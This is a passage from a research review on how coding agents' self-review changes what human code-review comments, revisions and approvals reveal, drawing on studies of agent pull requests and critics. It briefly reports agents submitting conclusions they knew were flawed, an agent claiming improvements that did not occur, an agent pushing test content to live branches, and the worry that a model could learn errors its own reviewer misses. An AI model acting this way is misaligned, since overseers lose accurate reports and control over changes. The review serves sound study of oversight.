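This shows that the notes didn't stop reviewers from thinking, but not that the catch rate stayed the same. A reviewer can dispute one note and still miss more defects than they would have without notes. How many prepared reviews SmartBear read is also unclear. Conley describes the 300 as a sample of all 2,500 reviews, which would mean only about 45 were prepared, but there may have been two samples.

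Conley found the second explanation more convincing, because a reviewer whom the author guides through a change is "in the passenger seat" and less inclined to object. Conley wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines with notes. A low number would still be ambiguous, because the authors could have fixed those lines while writing the notes. Comparing the code before and after the author wrote the notes would have been more useful, as would counting the faults later found in prepared and unprepared changes.

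A third possibility is that the preparation made no difference. Authors chose whether to write notes, and the ones who did may already have been more careful programmers. They may also have written notes mainly for large changes. In SmartBear's data, the number of defects found per thousand lines drops sharply for changes of more than 200 lines, so large changes would have had low figures with or without notes.

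A later experiment, described in *First Come First Served* (2022), gives some support to SmartBear's view of reviewers. Researchers showed participants a review comment that pointed out a bug, expecting them to look for more bugs of that type and overlook others. The participants didn't overlook the others, and the comment reminded them of a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for. But a comment like that gives reviewers a reason to be suspicious, and an author's note is more likely to reassure them, so the experiment doesn't rule out a blinding effect from notes like those at Cisco.

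SmartBear's explanation is plausible, but its study doesn't establish it, and both effects could have occurred. Both could also occur with coding agents, because an agent that reviews its own work also writes the description that the reviewer reads first. Suppose internal review removes 70 of 100 defects, and a confident description halves the reviewers' catch rate from 60 to 30 percent. The reviewers find 9 of the remaining 30 defects and miss 21. That is more than the 12 they would have missed at their usual rate, but fewer than the 40 they would have missed at that rate without internal review.

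How much a team can relax its reviewing without letting more defects escape therefore depends on *s*. If internal review removes 70 of the 100 defects, at most 30 can escape, even if nobody reads the pull requests. If it removes only 20, the reviewers have to catch at least half of the remaining 80, or more defects will escape than before.

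## Which errors internal review removes and which it leaves

Researchers can use benchmark tasks, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, to estimate *s*, the share of first-draft defects that internal review removes. Estimates in studies from 2026 are well below 100 percent.

### Self-checks and separate critics

In the broadest comparison, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested 17 ways of building checks into a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and determines when its work is done. They ran seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as configuring a web server's request log or rewriting a COBOL program in Python. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems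 from open-source projects and uses tests to check whether a patch solves them.

Some designs told the agent at the start to check its work, and others reminded it during the task. Completion checks stopped the agent when it tried to finish and made it look again. In the remaining designs, a separate critic examined the result and sent its findings to the agent. The critic, always the low-cost model Qwen3.7-Plus, could run its own tests but not change the code.

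| Type of check | Change on Terminal-Bench (percentage points) | Change on SWE-bench Verified (percentage points) | Cost, where 1 is no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the task | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Self-check at completion | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for designs that reject the agent's first attempt to finish |
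| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

Without any added check, the agents solved 55.1 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of SWE-bench tasks. The best critic designs raised these figures to 64.6 and 77.5 percent, so on balance they removed between a fifth and a quarter of the failures. The agents could already test their own work, so these gains are only what a critic adds to that testing.

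The critics helped mostly by trying cases the agent hadn't tested. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log entries, tested it and declared the job done. The critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, the pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the pattern. In the COBOL task, the critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL format leaves out.

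Self-checks at completion could also raise accuracy, but the best of them cost about 50% more than running with no added check, and Zhang and colleagues advise against self-checks of this kind. The checks sometimes did harm. When the harness prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a deployment, the agent pushed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed the task.

Later rounds of review removed fewer failures than the first. In one design, a single review on Terminal-Bench removed about 14 percent of the failures, and three more rounds together removed about 9 percent of the rest. Littlewood and colleagues' model predicts this pattern when the same check is repeated, because the early rounds remove the faults that are easiest to find.

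Zhang and colleagues also tested whether critics do better when they see the agent's whole session in addition to the task and the changes. The session raised the gains on Terminal-Bench from 5.9 and 6.9 points to 8.4 and 9.5, but made no consistent difference on SWE-bench. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters favoured the critics that hadn't seen the session. A session contains useful evidence of what the agent tried, but also the agent's reasons for thinking the result is right, which may mislead a critic. Including it also made the critic 29 to 43 percent more expensive on the coding benchmarks, so Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default.

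### From the first draft to the submitted version

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, came closer to measuring *s* itself. They ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench and had language models mark the point in each session where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the session up to that point and ran the official tests to see whether the first draft was correct.

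The agents checked their work in 99.5 percent of the sessions that produced a complete solution. The checks exposed an error in 61 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49 percent of those. At these rates, the agents would fix about 30 of every 100 wrong first drafts. They would submit about 31 that were still wrong even though a check had exposed a problem, and 39 without noticing a problem.

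These figures are rough because they multiply averages across ten agents whose repair rates ranged from 24 to 76 percent. They also count wrong solutions, each of which may contain several defects. Still, the two-stage model assumed that every repair works, and here about half failed. Counting each error found in a session log as removed would overestimate *s* by a factor of two.

When the agents' own checks reported an error, the solution was wrong 93 percent of the time, but only 52 percent of the solutions that passed were correct. The second figure is low partly because the tasks were hard. The checks passed 90 percent of the correct solutions and nearly 39 percent of the wrong ones. If 90 percent of first drafts were correct, as they might be for routine changes, about 95 percent of the solutions that passed checks with the same two rates would be correct.

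Errors that an agent misses in its first check tend to stay in the code. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Nobody told the agents when a stage had failed, and in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents got 62.7 percent of first stages right but 28.5 percent of whole features. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6 percent of first stages and completed 49.3 percent of the features.

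Wang and colleagues' agents overlooked 95 percent of errors, compared with 39 percent in Luo and colleagues' study, but the two figures cover different errors. Luo and colleagues included every wrong first draft, whereas Wang and colleagues looked at errors that had already survived one round of checks. Those errors were probably harder to find, and the agents rarely retested earlier stages. An agent that adds refunds to the billing function next month would probably build on the retry error without checking it again.

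Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. If some of the solutions that failed were acceptable, the agents' checks were somewhat better than these figures suggest.

### What has changed since the early studies

Early in 2023, papers such as *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* reported that models could improve their work by criticising it. Later that year, however, Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they revised their reasoning without outside feedback. Song (2026) starts from this result in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Olausson and colleagues, also in 2023, found that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained only modestly from repairing their own code, because they were poor at working out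 what was wrong with it.

Agents can now run their code, which gives them outside feedback on anything a test can show. Models have also improved, and some can now correct their code just by rereading it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run any code and had to return a final program.

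| Author | Solved without review | After review by the same model | After review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failures, which is surprising given Olausson and colleagues' results. Claude fixed only three of its ten failures and broke three programs that had worked. Claude took more than twice as long to write its drafts, so Xiang and colleagues suspect that it had already checked more while writing and that the errors left for a reviewer were harder.

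Internal review can also add defects, as it did in the 13 programs that GPT-5.5 broke. The set-up may exaggerate this, because a reviewer that has to return a whole program can rewrite one that already works. Olausson and colleagues observed that the largest gains come when a stronger model repairs a weaker model's code, which fits these results well.

### Why a critic misses what the author missed

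A critic is most useful when it misses different defects from the ones the author misses, so a model that reviews its own work starts at a disadvantage. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises work by Chen and colleagues on models that judge answers. The models preferred their own answers, mostly with good reason, because models that write better answers are also better judges. But the preference did harm on questions the model itself had got wrong, which are the ones where a team needs a critic.

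Song measured how often two reviewers miss the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each in separate sessions. A review by the same model in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors, and a review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 / 150), so some errors were hard for both models. Two reviews by Claude together found only 64 errors.

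Using a different model therefore helped, though perhaps only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the material where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The exact numbers are also uncertain because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

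Using a critic from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues that covered more than 350 models and was based largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem could grow as models improve.

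Song found little sign that a critic is biased by sharing the author's session, where it can see all the author's reasons. Claude did only slightly better in a new session than in the one where it had written the material. The difference wasn't significant, and it found much the same errors in both. A second pass in the same session did worse than the first, with fewer real errors found and more false alarms. The advantage of the separate critics in Zhang and colleagues' study may therefore come more from their own tests, or from being a different model, than from working in a new session.

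If the author has misread the task, a critic may have no way to tell. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a critic without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. In the contract error, the function consistently applies the list price, and if the prompt never mentions annual contracts, both author and critic lack the fact that would expose the mistake. The critic might catch it if given the sales department's pricing rules, but the prompt alone wouldn't help.

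Song's results suggest that such defects are hard to find. Claude found 48 percent of the planted factual errors but only 13 percent of the failures to handle context, and GPT-5.4 found 58 and 26 percent. For gaps in recovery from failure, the category closest to the retry error, Claude found 19 percent and GPT-5.4 found 34 percent. Only a third of the material was code, but both models found factual errors much more often than the other two types.

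An agent's tests can contain the same misreading as its code. An agent that thinks every customer pays the list price will write a test that checks for the list price, and the test will pass. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose engineering programs passed the agents' own checks and then failed an independent evaluation.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined the checks in their own published collection of agent loops and found 47 that could accept bad work, although the code had already passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to law reports on its list, so it missed invented cases cited to any other report. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 planted faults. They then missed 23.3 percent of a new kind of planted fault, which suggests that the earlier perfect score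 mostly showed that the checks suited the faults used in that test.

### Agents that find a flaw and submit anyway

In about half the cases where Luo and colleagues' agents found an error, the submitted solution was still wrong. Some of those agents presumably tried to fix the error and failed. In other studies, the agent often didn't change its conclusion.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks from published science. Each run ended with the agent reviewing its own report. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5 percent), the agent identified a serious problem and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In one run, an agent forecasting the load on a heating and cooling system noticed that its comparison method was broken. Changing one line would have fixed it, but the agent left it alone and opened its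 abstract with the wrong claim.

Most of these tasks had no tests, so they are a poor guide to how often coding agents ignore a failed test. They more closely resemble cases where a critic calls a design risky and no program can settle the matter. Another agent classified the runs, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts, but Fei and colleagues treat this group of failures as less certain than others. Their explanation, which would also apply to code, is that a self-review is only more text and nothing in the harness requires the agent to act on it. A harness could refuse the submission until the agent had changed either the result or the claim.

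In long loops, where an agent makes many rounds of changes, poor self-evaluation can undo earlier progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A visitor simulation hidden from the agent counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56 percent of them. When the loop accepted the agent's own verdicts, it lost 19 percent of the best result it had reached.

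A stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts wasn't much help. Of the changes it accepted, 44 percent made things worse, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. On another task, where the files showed whether a change had worked, it stopped accepting bad changes. This was a pilot with a single agent, but the contrast makes sense. A critic can see from the code that the function counts a day twice, but it may not be able to tell from the code whether a repeated charge bills the customer twice, because that depends on how the payment service treats the repeat.

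Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) argue in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* that a separate process should decide whether to accept an agent's work, because an agent that has stopped can't reopen its own task. They had such a process oversee an agent improving a wildfire model. The process rejected the version with the best overall score, which had made predictions for boreal forests much worse. This was only one run, but a coding agent that watches only the number of passing tests could similarly accept a change that improves the total while doing serious damage in one area.

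### What maintainers reject in code that passes tests

Good tests still leave out much of what human reviewers care about. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers, who decide what enters a project, didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the benchmark's tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

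METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' inconsistency. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. After the adjustment, the agents' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests.

Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, and the tests missed these functional faults. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. When Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor quality. An agent that stops when its tests pass gets no signal that these quality problems exist.

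METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also worked without the projects' automated checks. A critic with instructions about style might have caught some of what the maintainers disliked, as Copilot's critic did when it found overcomplicated code. But Zhang and colleagues' coding benchmarks measure only whether the tests pass.

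### The evidence by type of defect

Syntax errors should be the easiest for an agent to remove, because the code won't run and the error message usually says where the problem is. Few studies have measured this directly. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) examined code that still gave wrong results after models had received the compiler's error messages. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, faulty logic caused 70 percent of the remaining errors, and in another 23 percent the model got stuck reasoning and wrote no code. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, syntax was still the most common cause, at 40 percent.

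*Broken by Default* (2026) used 89 pieces of model-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable. When the researchers asked each model to look for vulnerabilities in its own code, the models flagged 70 of the 89, or 79 percent. They had written the flaws anyway, so a separate security review seems worthwhile even with the same model. But these models were told to look for vulnerabilities, and a critic that only checks whether a feature works might notice fewer. The agent would also have to repair what it found.

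| Type of defect | What internal review does | Evidence that internal review removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Probably removes almost all of it when a capable agent runs its code | Thin, though the reason is straightforward |
| Failing tests | Exposes the failure if the agent runs the test, but the repair may not work | Moderate: Luo and colleagues' agents repaired about half of the wrong solutions in which any check had exposed an error |
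| Logic | Removes part of it, especially where one more test case would show the fault | Strong that it removes some: several controlled studies agree, but the share varies widely between models |
| Security | Finds many flaws when someone asks for them | Moderate for finding them, weak for repairing them |
| Misread intent | Removes little unless the critic has information that the author lacked | Weak: mainly argument, plus low detection of missing context in Song's experiment |
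| Design | May improve style if the critic has instructions about it | Weak: METR shows that tests leave many such problems, but not how many a critic would remove |

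## What review comments, revisions and approvals still measure

If agents' review of their own work leaves reviewers less to comment on, the loss to overseers depends on how informative the comments were before. Among human programmers, review comments were already a weak guide to defects.

### The review record before agents

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review in 2012 with what they got. They watched 17 developers and testers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing code, and 44 percent of the programmers ranked it first. But only 14 percent of the comments were about defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition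 in an "if" statement. Another 29 percent suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as deleting unused code.

The main obstacle was understanding the change. Programmers said finding defects took a deeper understanding than any other purpose of review, and questions and answers about what the code did and why were the second most common type of comment. Reviewers who knew the files could find subtle problems, while some who didn't admitted they looked for obvious bugs. Likewise, in the billing example, it took a reviewer who knew about annual contracts to catch the contract error.

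Written comments never captured the whole review, because reviewers went to ask the author about the change in person 20 to 40 percent of the time. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so their percentages don't cover reviews without comments.

Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, studied what authors changed during review rather than what reviewers wrote. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that consistently reviewed every change: ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. They then classified more than 1,400 changes that authors had made during review. About three quarters made the code easier to read or maintain, and the rest affected what it did.

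Between 10 and 22 percent of these changes didn't follow from any written comment. ConQAT's developers explained that authors had almost always thought of them on their own. Authors made such changes only when the reviewer had also asked for something, so a comment may prompt people to look at their own work again. Counting only comments would have missed these changes.

In two of the three samples that Beller and colleagues drew, more than half of the tasks passed review without any changes. The ConQAT developers said this was because much of the recent work in their project came from two programmers who were used to working together. Beller and colleagues suspected that the GROMACS reviewers were less strict. Years before anyone used coding agents, a low number of changes during review could therefore mean good drafts in one project and lenient reviewers in another.

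Other researchers have asked whether code that gets more review has fewer defects later. In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh examined three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and measured review coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed), participation (how involved the reviewers were) and the reviewers' expertise in that part of the code. All three measures were significantly linked to defects found after release. In these projects, low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

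Mockus (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the original data and repeated the study with data from Google's Chrome browser. In both, the estimated effect of review on defects depended heavily on which other variables were in the statistical model, and models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. A module's earlier defects, its size and who had written it were the strongest predictors. Review mattered only indirectly. For example, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more.

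Review may still have prevented many defects in these projects. But a manager who already knew a file's size and history would have learned little about its future defects from the review record. The record was better evidence that a second person had engaged with the change, and a detailed comment also showed that they understood it.

### Most merged agent pull requests show no corrections

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests from popular open-source projects, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Of the 364 that maintainers had merged, 288 (79.1 percent) showed no feedback loop, meaning the agent made no revisions in response to a reviewer and no reviewer added commits. In 28 cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer changed the code. The remaining 20 were unclear.

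A reviewer may fix the code without commenting, so a comment count can miss half of the visible corrections. Most of the corrections that Peralta and colleagues saw concerned missing tests, the configuration of automated checks, or the project's conventions. An agent could often find such problems itself if it had the project's rules.

Many human pull requests also need no corrections, so the 79.1 percent is weak evidence that reviewers approve agent code without checking it properly. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code with the same number that the same developers had written without it, mostly in early 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8 percent of the agent pull requests and 91.0 percent of the human ones. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9 percent of the agent ones and 58.5 percent of the human ones needed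 no revision. Of the agent pull requests that did need revision, 47.7 percent had bugs fixed, so reviewers and authors were still finding faults after submission.

The two studies cover different agents and define a correction differently, so the gap between 54.9 and 79.1 percent doesn't mean that agents improved or that reviewers became careless. Neither study can distinguish good first drafts from repaired drafts or drafts with missed defects.

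Rejections are no easier to interpret. Peralta and colleagues found clear signs of agent failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the code didn't work, in only 35.7 percent of 353 rejected pull requests. Another 31.2 percent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone having already made the same change. For the remaining 33.1 percent, nothing on the pull request explained the decision.

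*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 600 rejected pull requests. In 38 percent, no person had engaged meaningfully with the change before it closed. Duplicates made up 24 percent, and failed builds or tests 17 percent. Internal review can reduce the last group, because an agent can run the tests before it submits, but it won't get a pull request read when no maintainer has time for it. If agents fix more of their failing tests, the remaining rejections will be an even weaker measure of the quality of their code.

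### One dataset behind many of these results

Peralta and colleagues and Ehsani and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. So did several other teams whose results appear below. When their findings agree, it is partly because they studied the same pull requests.

Codex wrote 65 percent of the 33,596 pull requests in the part of the collection that covers popular projects, so an average over all of them mostly describes Codex. Of the 167 Codex pull requests in Peralta and colleagues' merged sample, 165 show no feedback loop. Without the Codex pull requests, the share of the sample with no feedback loop falls from 79 to 62 percent.

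Much of the data comes from the first half of 2025. The agents could already run tests, so they did some internal review, but most of the figures predate the critics that Google and GitHub added to their agents later that year and are therefore best read as a baseline. Current agents probably leave even fewer corrections on the pull request, though nobody can work out from AIDev how many fewer.

### Why agents differ in acceptance

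Acceptance rates differ widely between agents, but the ranking depends on which pull requests researchers count. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, started from AIDev's list of Python projects and collected closed pull requests up to November 2025. The table compares their figures with those from the two studies above.

| Agent | All pull requests in popular projects (Ehsani and colleagues) | Closed pull requests, without those only bots reviewed (Peralta and colleagues) | Closed pull requests in Python projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
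|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 71% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 71% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 61% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 54% | 38% |
| Copilot | 43% | 59% | 69% |

Copilot comes last in the first column but well ahead of Devin in the third. Part of the difference arises because the first column includes pull requests that were still open. The rest is presumably because each agent works in a different mix of projects, some with stricter rules than others.

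Acceptance rates also depend on when a pull request is opened. At launch, GitHub's Copilot agent pushed unfinished work to a draft pull request, so even abandoned attempts could be recorded. Codex users may have looked at the result first and opened a pull request only if they liked it. Suppose two agents each make 100 attempts, 45 of which are good enough to merge. The first agent opens a pull request for every attempt and has an acceptance rate of 45 percent. The second shows its attempts to a developer, who discards 40 bad ones. It submits the other 60 and has an acceptance rate of 75 percent, although it is no better at programming.

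This would also help explain how quickly maintainers decide. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that half of the Codex pull requests in AIDev had a decision within an hour. The median was 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. An immediate merge may mean that the developer read the change before opening the pull request, or that they never read it.

### Who reviews agent code, and how their habits change

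Some agent pull requests get no human review, though this has become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different collection of public projects into 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human pull requests.

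Much of this review is not independent. Agarwal and colleagues report that only the developer who had set the agent to work examined 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, while only the author examined 21.5 percent of human ones. Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who assigned the task counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems safer for oversight, because someone who wrote the prompt is likely to share its omissions. In the billing example, a developer who forgot to mention annual contracts might also forget to check for them.

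Reviewers may also become more likely to approve agents' pull requests as they get used to agents. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The average approval rate rose from 30.5 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6 percent in the second half. Among the 173 most active reviewers, it rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8 percent in the last tenth.

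Yu and colleagues see this as habituation, in which people relax after a run of acceptable work. The data fit that explanation and several others. The agents may have improved between January and July 2025, or developers may have learned which tasks to give them. Either change would give reviewers better code, which they should approve more often. To show that reviewers had become less careful, researchers would need to know how many defects reviewers missed early and late, and approvals don't contain that information. Not every reviewer followed the average, either, since 28 percent approved less often in the later half.

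The review comments averaged about 18 words at both the beginning and the end, and by standard measures they stayed just as varied, technical and constructive. A more elaborate comparison of their content showed that individual reviewers' styles had shifted, but in no common direction. If reviewers became less careful, a manager reading their comments would probably not have noticed.

Agarwal and colleagues' result and Yu's can both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues treat them as opposed because oversight seems to strengthen in one and weaken in the other. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how often reviewers approved. A team could review more of its agents' pull requests while looking less closely at each.

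### Two company figures that depend on who looks

OpenAI uses review comments to monitor its code reviewer. The same model also writes code, so the company wants to know whether the model might learn to make errors that its own review misses. Trębacz and colleagues admit that they have no clean way to measure this, so they instead compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues on pull requests by Codex and by people. Its comments led to code changes 46 percent of the time on Codex pull requests and 53 percent of the time on human ones. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is about equally effective on both, so oversight has not weakened much.

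OpenAI's engineers distort this comparison when they run the same reviewer before they push their code. Suppose Codex would make 100 findings on a group of human pull requests, and the authors agree with 60. If nobody runs a review before pushing, all 100 appear as comments and 60 percent lead to a change. If the authors run the review early on half of the work, they fix the 30 findings they agree with and ignore the other 20. The later review repeats those 20 and adds the 50 from the other half, which makes 70 comments, and 30 of them lead to a change. The rate drops from 60 to 43 percent, although the first drafts and the reviewer are the same.

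This effect lowers the figure for whichever runs the early review more often, people or the Codex agent. OpenAI doesn't publish how often either runs it, so the true gap could be wider than seven points or reversed. OpenAI does acknowledge a different bias, since agents and people work on different kinds of changes.

The share of Codex's own pull requests that receive a comment, 36 percent, has the same weakness. If it fell to 20 percent next year because Codex had started making errors its reviewer can't detect, the drop would look like an improvement.

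A second test by Trębacz and colleagues avoids part of the problem. They took issues that people had already confirmed and measured how many the reviewer found again with different amounts of computation. The reviewer found more of the known issues in human code than in Codex's code, and the gap widened when it had less computation. Because the set of issues is fixed, early reviews can't shrink it during the test. But the set contains only issues that an earlier version of the reviewer had found, so errors that Codex consistently overlooks would be missing.

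At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the company introduced an automated reviewer for its own engineers, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The engineers' code is unlikely to have become three times worse. In the two-stage model, *h* went up, and existing problems became visible.

If the pull requests were otherwise similar, about 38 in every 100 had contained something worth commenting on that nobody had written down. A manager who took the earlier 16 percent as a sign of clean code would therefore have been badly wrong. In one pull request, a single changed line would have stopped a service from verifying its users, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

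The comparison is rough, since Anthropic doesn't define "substantive" and its engineers' output tripled within a year, which may have left human reviewers less time for each change. Not every comment points to a defect. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored some wrong findings without marking them. The reviewer also finds problems more often in larger changes. It found something in 84 percent of changes with more than 1,000 lines and in 31 percent of those with fewer than 50. If agents start to submit larger changes, the number of comments will rise even if the quality of each line stays the same.

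The 54 percent figure could also fall again. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a command that reviews a change on the programmer's own computer. If programmers routinely run it before opening a pull request, many findings will never appear there.

### The case for ending human review

Human comments reveal little about defects, and Monperrus argues that people don't need to review most of the changes agents make. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on review, and agents now write code faster than people can read it. Review therefore delays the team, and it gives little protection once reviewers approve changes without properly checking them. Monperrus would let agents approve routine changes and have people review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

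The argument is strongest on defects. Anthropic's figures suggest that an automated reviewer can find many that people had not mentioned, and agents have continued to improve since Monperrus wrote. The independent reviewing agents that Monperrus recommends would help, though they could still miss the same things, as the two models in Song's experiment did.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found that maintainers merged 45.2 percent of the AIDev pull requests with comments only from bots, compared with 68.4 percent of those with comments only from people. They conclude that bots can't replace human reviewers. But maintainers may have left the least promising pull requests to the bots, in which case the bots didn't cause the low rate. Chowdhury and Ferdous also found that most of the bots' comments on rejected pull requests contained little of use,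 though they judged this mainly by keywords, and the bots date from 2025.

The argument is weaker for another purpose of review, spreading knowledge. Monperrus suggests that agents can explain each change to anyone who asks, and do it better than a busy colleague. That may be true, but having an explanation available doesn't show that anyone has read it. When a reviewer asks a good question about a billing function, the team knows that at least two people have thought about how it works. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose informal conversations and proposes pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

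Human reviewers also know things that aren't in the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 comments on agent pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026. In 6.5 percent of them, the reviewer named an existing function, file or other item that the change hadn't touched, for example to point out an established pattern the agent could have followed. The real share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. Such comments were more common in larger projects.

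An agent can search a codebase too, so a good critic might replace many of these comments. It would have more trouble with facts that aren't in the codebase, such as the sales department's promise to annual customers. Farrag found a similar pattern in human pull requests, which suggests that reviewers do this for everyone, not only to make up for what agents don't know.

Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' views from 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads. A common worry was that teams would end up with code that none of their members understood. Agarwal and colleagues theorise that agents can make software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The theory is built from opinions, and they present it as something to test, but it fits McIntosh's finding that reviewers' expertise was linked to later defects. It also implies that a team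 can't count reviews to find out whether agents have made its software better or worse.

The last objection concerns accountability. Monperrus acknowledges that when an agent approves a harmful change, nobody has clearly made the decision, and answers that ethical questions belong in product planning and in monitoring after release. Good planning would have covered annual contracts, but somebody must still be answerable for putting this billing function into use. Anthropic has people approve pull requests even though its automated reviewer reads nearly all of them.

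A human approval puts a person's name on a change, but the name means little if that person never read the code or if an agent used their account to approve it. Teams could therefore let agents do most of the defect searching and ask the human reviewer a narrower question, such as whether the change does what the business needs. The reviewer's short written answer would be better evidence of review than the approval alone.

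### What use each measure still has

Internal review affects the common review measures in different ways.

| Measure | What it suggested among humans | How internal review shifts it | What use remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment count | How much reviewers found to question, mostly readability and small errors | Falls when the agent fixes easy problems first | Comparing similar changes while the reviewers and the internal review stay the same |
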